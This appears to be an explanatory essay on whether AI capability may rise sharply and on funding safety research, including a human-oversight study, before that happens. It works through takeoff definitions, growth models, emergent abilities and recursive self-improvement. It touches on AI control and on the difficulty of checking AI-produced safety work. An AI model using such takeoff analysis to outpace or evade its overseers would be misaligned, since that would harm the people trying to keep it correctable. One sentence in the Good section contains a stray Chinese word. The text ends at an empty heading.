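# Expecting a "hockey stick" in AI capability, and the case for starting safety research before it

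## The argument and its premises

AI systems have grown more capable year after year, and many people who build, study or fund them think this growth could at some point speed up sharply. They often call such a curve a "hockey stick" because it rises slowly and then steeply. Some of them conclude that research on making AI safe, and on the people who have to oversee it, needs funding before the steep rise begins, because afterwards there will be too little time to do the work.

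Suppose a charitable foundation has to decide about one such project in December 2026. A university group asks for $5 million to follow several hundred people for three years as they supervise AI systems at work, and to find out when they stop catching the systems' mistakes. The foundation will have the results at the end of 2029 if it pays now, or at the end of 2031 if it waits two years. Waiting would let the group study newer systems and the foundation learn more about which dangers are serious, and AI might by then do part of the analysis for less money. But if capability rises sharply in 2030, the delayed study will be only half done when companies most need its results.

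### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. Most current models learn from data rather than following rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how developers build one. In pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing power, the developer feeds the model an immense amount of text, images or other data for weeks or months so that it learns general patterns. The developer then refines the model for particular uses and tests it. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A high benchmark score often overstates how useful a model is in practice, so a curve of benchmark scores is an imperfect picture of capability.

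Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, and on detecting and limiting harm when they do not. Safeguards are technical and organisational measures that prevent or limit such harm, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon or a rule that a person must approve every payment an AI system makes. Human factors is the study of how people perform when they operate or supervise machines, and how to design for their limits. The foundation's three-year project belongs to this field.

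Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff of months or less counts as fast and one of years as slow, though some writers draw the lines elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades to centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by economic growth, as one in which output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. Even that would be extremely rapid by historical standards, so someone who predicts a "slow" takeoff may still be predicting an upheaval.

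### The five premises

The case for paying now rests on five claims:

1. AI capability may rise sharply.
2. There may be little usable warning before it does.
3. Some safety research has a lead time, from start to usable result, that later money cannot shorten.
4. Work done beforehand will still apply to the systems that come after.
5. The labour available during the rise, including the labour of AI systems, will not fill the gap.

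If all five premises are true, later grants cannot make up for what a funder loses by waiting. The conclusion is therefore that funders should fund safety research now.

People usually expect a sharp rise because AI helps with AI research, which produces better AI, which helps more. Nobody knows yet how strong this feedback loop will be. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) presents four OECD scenarios for 2030 and treats them all as plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates. Even steady progress can outpace a three-year study if it is fast enough, but if progress turns sharply upward, the foundation also cannot estimate from today's pace how much time it has left.

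A reliable alarm would solve that problem. The foundation could keep its $5 million and release it when the alarm went off. For a three-year study, though, the alarm would have to come more than three years ahead and be clear enough to convince the foundation's board. According to Sarma and colleagues, it might fail if AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it before the public sees any of the resulting systems. Individual abilities can also appear abruptly. For instance, models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Christiano expects smoother progress overall, with AI speeding up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and with effects that outsiders can observe at each stage. If Christiano is right, the foundation will get some warning, but possibly less than three years.

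How much notice a funder needs depends on the research. Some projects go faster with more money, because the researchers can hire staff, rent computers and run experiments side by side. Others have steps that must happen in sequence. No budget can give a study's participants three years of experience in six months, and a doctoral student takes years to become an independent researcher however generous the stipend. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this property serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. This argument for early money therefore doesn't cover safety research that a funder can speed up later by hiring more people. Ord also discusses nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing from a distance which work will help, which is a reason to wait.

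The argument also requires early results to stay true. This is in some tension with its claim of urgency, because a rise steep enough to make early work urgent may bring systems so different that the work no longer applies to them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, point out that some aspects of robustness, meaning dependable behaviour in new situations, improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a result from a small model holds for a large one. Findings about people may last longer, since human attention will probably flag in 2031 much as it does now, even if the systems people supervise have changed completely. For most other safety research, funders have no good way to check in advance how much will still apply.

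If AI speeds up research on AI, it should speed up safety research too, and a foundation that waits might get the labour of thousands of AI researchers for the price of a few human ones. But Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that relying on powerful AI to defend against misuse is circular, because people first have to learn how to make that AI safe. A similar worry applies to AI that does safety research, because someone has to be able to tell whether its results are sound, though the worry is weaker where results are easy to check. AI labour also can't shorten the foundation's study, which has to watch people for three years.

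### How sure a funder has to be

The five premises rest on a further assumption, that more capable AI can do more harm. Without it, a sharp rise in capability would be no reason to hurry. Some evidence already supports it. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little human help, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Both attackers and defenders can use that skill, and it is uncertain who gains more. The assumption is only about possible harm, which can grow with capability even if the benefits grow too.

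The foundation needs to think only that there is a real chance of a sharp rise in capability between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031, when the two-year delay would matter. In that period, the earlier version of the study would be ready but the delayed one would not. A rise in 2027 would come too early for either version, and by 2035 both would be ready.

Write *p* for the chance of a turn in those two years. Let *q* be the chance that the early results would then still apply and that nobody, human or machine, could supply them in time by other means. Let *V* be what the results would be worth in that case, and *C* the extra cost of paying early, such as lost interest and work on systems that soon go out of date. Considering only the benefit in a sharp rise, paying now is the better choice when

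*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

If *p* is 10%, *q* is 50% and *C* is $1 million (all invented figures), the results would have to be worth more than $20 million when they are needed. If *p* is 2%, they would have to be worth more than $100 million. A study that helps to prevent one large accident could be worth more than either amount, but a study of marginal interest would not. The inequality leaves out any good the project does if the sharp rise never comes, which could be considerable because people already supervise AI systems.

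Estimates of the chance of a sudden speed-up vary, but they are not negligible. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting skills). Neither figure is an estimate of *p* in the foundation's problem, which concerns two particular years.

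Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, likewise argues that people can plan wisely even though the date of transformative AI is deeply uncertain, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many research investments would not mature in time to be useful. A funder who expects the turn within a year should probably look for projects that produce results within months, and leave three-year studies to funders who expect it later.

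### From Good's essay to the present

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, according to a timeline of early writing in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) described how this could happen. People could使用 a good enough machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make,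 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

That condition leaves part of the safety work to the machine. Good returned to the idea in 1982, writing that one approach "that cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that hinder building an ethical one. This is an early form of the hope that AI will do the safety work people have not finished.

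In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He reasoned that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider the possibility. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and no one did. That mistake does not refute an argument from a small chance, but it does show that safety work can begin before there is anything suitable to test it on. Safety researchers in 1970 would have had no system resembling today's models on which to test a safeguard, while researchers in 2026 have many.

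The modern claim owes much of its standing to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and colleagues wrote that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were on safety, and that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They thought more computing power alone would not solve the open problems, and they did not know whether technical work could solve them in time. Their comparison of costs rests on the scale of the possible harm. They did not estimate either cost, so the comparison supports preparing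 early in general but cannot settle whether a particular $5 million grant is worth making.

The 1–3% figure is out of date. At the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety papers made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (excluding that year's NeurIPS). A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts. The 1–3% figure covers different publications, but the share within the conference count rose more than fivefold in three years. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 concern interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only nine concern control, which aims to prevent damage even from a system that is trying to cause it. None of the count's 17 categories covers human factors, the field of the foundation's study.

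Safety research's share of AI papers also does not measure its share of AI funding. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of that meeting, reports that total AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy.

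## What counts as a sharp rise in capability

People use "hockey stick" for at least four kinds of curve: steady exponential growth plotted on a linear scale, a trend that bends upward, a trend with a single leap, and a trend whose growth rate keeps rising. These curves can look alike for a year or more, but they would give the foundation very different amounts of time to prepare.

### Four shapes of growth

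Suppose some measure of capability doubles every four months, or grows eightfold a year. This is close to the recent pace of the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Let *y*₀ be the starting level and *t* the number of months since the start.

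**Steady exponential growth** follows

*y* = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/4).

If capability doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in thirty-six months and ends at 512 times its starting level. On an ordinary axis, the first two years look flat and the last few months look almost vertical, even though the growth rate never changes. Extending the chart by another year moves the apparent bend to the right. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve is a straight line.

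**A one-off step** multiplies the level once, by *k*, and leaves the pace alone. From the month of the step onwards,

*y* = *k* × *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/4).

A tenfold step gives 5,120 at month 36. On this trend, a tenfold gain normally takes 13 months, so every later system arrives 13 months earlier. This is a discontinuity in the strict sense, a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted.

**A change of slope** leaves the level alone and alters the pace. If the doubling time falls from four months to two at month 18, then from that month

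*y* = *y*₀ × 2^(18/4) × 2^((*t* − 18)/2).

That makes 4.5 doublings in the first half and nine in the second, for a total increase of about 11,600-fold. An observer would notice nothing in month 18 itself.

**Hyperbolic growth** has a growth rate that keeps rising. Let each doubling take 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24. However many of these intervals one adds up, the sum never passes 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The formula is

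*y* = *y*₀ × (40/(40 − *t*))^6.58,

where 6.58 is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.9. It gives about 3.8 million at month 36 and diverges at month 40. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, the formula has to fail before then, but nothing in it shows when. The time horizon is an odd case, because it could diverge without anything infinite happening. Many people expect it to grow faster than exponentially, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, since a model that can plan and correct its errors well enough for multiweek tasks should manage multimonth ones too. A model that could finish a task of any length would have an unlimited time horizon and still be a finite machine.

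| Shape | Level at month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month when the level reaches 512 | Months for the next 512-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 8 | 64 | 512 | 36 | 36 |
| Tenfold step at month 18 | 8 | 640 | 5,120 | 23 | 36 |
| Doubling time halves at month 18 | 8 | 181 | 11,600 | 27 | 18 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million | 24.5 | 9.5 |

The last two columns matter most for planning research. Suppose the foundation expects steady growth and funds a three-year study timed to finish when capability has risen 512-fold. Under any of the other shapes, the study would be 9 to 13 months late. It would be latest under the step, but the old pace then returns, so a second three-year study could again be ready for the next 512-fold rise. After the change of slope, a second study would have only 18 months. Under hyperbolic growth it would have less than ten,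 and each later study would have even less, so any work that needs three years has to be well under way before the curve gets steep.

The foundation could not easily tell which curve it was on. At month 12, the hyperbolic path is ahead of the steady one by about six weeks' progress, a gap that ordinary measurement noise could hide. At month 24, the step looks far more alarming than the change of slope, although the change of slope overtakes it around month 31. Real data are no easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit combined a step with a change of slope, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

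The answer can also depend on which models an observer can see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single step and no change of pace, but that the public and unreleased models together are not. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, using many indicators because no single one is reliable.

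Anyone who claims that capability has turned upward also has to name the scale, because a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another. Capability has no natural unit, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, so equal gains on an index need not be equal gains in ability. Epoch AI's researchers, for instance, took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting anything, so an exponential curve on their chart is a double exponential in hours.

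### Takeoff measured by the economy

World output does have a unit, and *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) bases its test for a slow takeoff on it. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year and, likewise, doubles over eight years before it doubles in two. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes over 23 years.

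Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone builds AI that can double world output in a year, someone should build AI that raises it by, say, 50%, and he thought this would probably happen years earlier. People who expect a fast takeoff doubt that the slightly worse version would be nearly as useful. Their best analogy is with chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans but have no economy. Christiano found the analogy weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability, whereas AI developers are trying to improve both.

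Economic output may respond late even when AI improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays fixed while AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, the economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%. At the start of these five years, AI accounts for about 1% of output, and an economist could reasonably overlook it.

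Over those four earlier years output rises 1.98-fold, just short of the doubling that Christiano's definition requires, so a steady exponential falls almost exactly on the border between slow and fast. The takeoff would count as fast if AI output quadrupled each year and as slow if it grew 2.5-fold. In this model the definition measures how quickly AI output grows but doesn't measure whether that growth ever sped up.

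Capability can also jump inside a laboratory while the economy barely changes, since a company may use a model for its own research before selling access to it. The mathematical results of October 2026 came from such an unreleased model, and proofs of old conjectures add next to nothing to GDP. A foundation that relied on economic growth as its warning would therefore be warned late. Christiano's definition is still useful for its original purpose of arguing about what the world will be like when very powerful AI arrives.

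### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already had some practice telling real jumps from apparent ones in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities, including multi-step reasoning, that small models lacked and larger ones had. Scores on tests of these abilities stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply beyond some size. If abilities really appear this way, testing current models gives little warning of what future ones will be able to do.

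Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right independently with the same probability, and the grader gives credit only for a perfect answer. A model with 50% accuracy per part gets credit 0.1% of the time, rising to 11% at 80% accuracy and 60% at 95%. Even if accuracy per part improves steadily, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that progress follows a predictable curve under a smoother measure, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of text. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could make small compounding gains look like emergence.

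That did not settle every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They used the share of correct answers and two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score, a measure of prediction error. The models did no better than guessing on all three measures until their pretraining loss, which is how badly they predicted text, fell below a threshold, and then they improved. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

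Later reviews take a middle position. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do once the data changed, so loss is not a complete guide to a model's abilities either.

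An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for safety planning. A cyberattack that gets nine steps out of ten right usually fails, so the danger can go from negligible to serious while the underlying skill improves fairly steadily. A smooth measure gives warning only if someone is tracking it and knows the level at which the whole attack starts to work.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provided a much bigger test in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Log-perplexity is another way of reporting pretraining loss, measured here on OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural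 logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. Log-perplexity fell faster in 2026, but the percentages alone would not lead a reader to expect a revolution in mathematics.

The results were abrupt by comparison. In September 2026 the new model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of about 4,000 long-standing problems it had posed (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). The average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), 90 of the solved problems were on a ranked list of the top 500 open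 problems in mathematics, and most of the solutions came from a single prompt. In a November lecture covered by BetaKit (2026), Christiano said that October's advances surpassed those of the previous decade and asked whether machine learning could be next.

Some of the abruptness comes from how people count results and from when OpenAI chose to look for them and publish them. One false step invalidates a proof, so the number of solved problems is the same kind of all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that OpenAI expanded its work on open problems after its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI then released hundreds of results on one day.

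Smaller steps had come before. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February an internal model solved about five of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, up from two earlier in its training. In August the company announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model's share of the work would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total. The counts then rose from ten to more than a hundred in September and 372 in October. Four or five data points, on problems of different difficulty, are too few to distinguish a step from a change of slope or a hyperbola.

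In *FrontierMath Erdős*, an outside test from the same months, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August, based on their interest and difficulty. They gave five AI systems one attempt and $300 per problem and accepted only computer-checkable proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The October release drew on a stronger, unreleased model, which solved about 9% of a much broader set of problems, so the two results are compatible. But someone who had seen only the outside test would probably have expected less progress that autumn. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that announced successes are a poor substitute for such tests because companies do not usually disclose how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve. OpenAI did give a total in October,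 but it did not list the failures.

Mathematicians had predicted the kind of event but not its date. In December 2025, Terence Tao told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within the next few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. The sweep began about ten months later. Pachocki likewise wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A funder tracking log-perplexity might learn that a change was coming without knowing which safeguard to fund.

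### How often other technologies have jumped

One way to judge the chance of a step in AI is to ask how often other technologies have had one. The research group AI Impacts studied this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected historical data on trends such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. They estimated the past rate of progress in each trend and expressed each new advance in years of progress at that rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that lifts it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

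The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it exceeded ten years of progress and large if it exceeded a hundred. They called it robust if the new point clearly broke with a well-formed trend. Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 contained a substantial discontinuity, 15 a large one and 12 a large and robust one. They found 88 substantial discontinuities, but only ten events produced a large and robust one. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. The study found no substantial discontinuity in its two AI trends, which were the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate in image recognition around AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012. The researchers had only two years of data from before AlexNet.

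Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%, but AI Impacts treats its figures as loose upper bounds because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started from a list of 50 technologies and found 12 with a "big" discontinuity. Its author guessed that about four of these (8% of the list) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thought even that might be too high.

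The counts also depend on which curve the researchers took as normal. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years against a linear or exponential trend, and none against a hyperbolic one. Jumps were also much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person per day. The sixteen trends of the first kind account for 73 of the 88 discontinuities, and the six of the second kind account for two. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives at first. A leap on an AI benchmark may likewise bring a smaller gain in practical use.

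In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged the default chance of a large jump near human-level AI to be quite low. It found the arguments that AI is different uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

That is decent evidence against a leap of a century's progress, or even a decade's, but much smaller jumps would also matter to the foundation. On a trend that doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. The tenfold step in the worked example is worth 13 months of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it, though a step that size would make a three-year study more than a year late. AI Impacts' count also excludes changes in the rate of progress, and the same histories contain several. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press.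 After the discovery of a new superconductor in 1987, the annual rise in the record temperature for superconductivity increased from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7.

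## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

AI might design better AI, because AI research is largely intellectual work and AI systems keep improving at such work. This differs from the printing press, which sped up book production but did not design better presses.

### The feedback loop

AI first takes over part of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and searching for better training methods. This work produces better AI, which takes over more of the research or does the same tasks faster and more cheaply, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement.

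AI is already helping to improve AI, though modestly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that cut the training time of language models by 1% by finding algorithmic improvements. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

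This kind of loop can speed up or slow down. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one may be harder to find. Progress accelerates only if productivity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The threshold

The simplest growth model assumes that AI already does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Only the software improves. Let *S* be software quality, measured so that doubling *S* lets the same chips run twice as many equally able AI researchers. Let *E* be all the research effort spent so far, and let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles once. If both start at 1, then

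*S* = *E*^*r*.

If *r* is 1.2, software quality doubles 1.2 times when total research effort doubles. The software is then 2.3 times as good, so the chips do 2.3 times as much research per month. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last, but at 2.3 times the speed it takes only 87% as long. Each later doubling also takes 87% as long as the one before.

With *r* = 0.8, the first doubling of effort makes software only 1.74 times as good. The second doubling takes twice as much work, but the AI workforce has grown only 1.74-fold, so it takes 15% longer. Progress therefore slows even though AI is doing all the research. At *r* = 1, the workforce grows as fast as the work, and the pace stays constant.

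In this model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| *r* | Each doubling of software, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
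| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 1.7 years |

During the foundation's three-year study, software would improve about 21-fold if *r* were 0.8, 64-fold if it were 1, and 590-fold if it were 1.2. At *r* = 2, the formula goes to infinity after 20 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth before the study ended. In the earlier worked example of a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.18.

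The formula ignores the effort that researchers waste by duplicating one another's work. Including it changes the speeds but leaves the threshold at 1.

### Estimates of the return on research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published results. In 2025 reports by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6), based on computer vision. An estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12). Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI got 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21).

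Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.33 doublings of efficiency. Research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year, which is 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07. Tadepalli acknowledges a weakness in the estimate, which is that the two trends cover different periods.

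All but one of these ranges include 1, so the estimates are compatible with both an explosion and a fade. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. One of Tadepalli's sources uses the falling price of a given score on a science benchmark. It implies gains of 3.2-fold a year, which would put *r* at about 1.4. Another accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only 2.6-fold of it was independent of the scale of training, and that part alone would put *r* at about 0.1. The lower figure matters because a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips may miss gains that appear only as training scales up.

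In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. They think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million additional AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them, or they might design better experiments, learn more from small ones and discard bad ideas without testing them. Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing power by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and additional labour keeps speeding up research. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits the pace of research.

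Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more computing power per employee, and the size of this response gives σ. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then made a second estimate, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest AI models. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. This estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional labour achieves nothing without additional experiments.

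Twenty-seven observations are too few to establish which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

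Even if σ is below 1, research could speed up a lot before reaching the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days. The limit depends heavily on σ. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, research effort can grow by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 32 when σ is 0.83, 4 when it is two-thirds, and 2 when it is one-half. Even with a limit of 2, six years' worth of software progress could happen during the three years of the foundation's study.

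Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models, so the number of experiments grows along with labour. This reply works if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed quality. If they always have to use models near the frontier, it fails, because companies then use the efficiency gain to run larger experiments instead of more of them.

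The number of chips would not stay fixed over several years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a wider loop in which AI also helps research in other sectors and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to runaway growth within six years. A foundation that expected this path would expect to have more time to prepare than one that expected runaway growth from software alone in two years.

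### Tasks that resist automation

The simple model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. Suppose every task is indispensable and AI does half of them instantly. The human researchers can then give all their time to the other half, and research goes at most twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the tasks, research can go up to ten times as fast, and at 99%, up to a hundred times. Economists call the way slow tasks limit overall progress the Baumol effect. The effect is weaker if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. Under Tadepalli's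 central assumption about this, automating 90% of tasks could make research up to about 370 times as fast.

An explosion in this model requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the compute needed to run it to fall quickly enough. Otherwise, either people slow the work down, or a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with less compute for each. Each requirement has its own version of *r*, and both have to exceed 1.

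The 1.07 above is the return for efficiency. To estimate the return for capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and found that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is more likely than capability to limit progress.

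That result assumes that a task's length measures its difficulty, so that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. On the other hand, the model counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency, which may understate its effect. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

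### Harder ideas and long training runs

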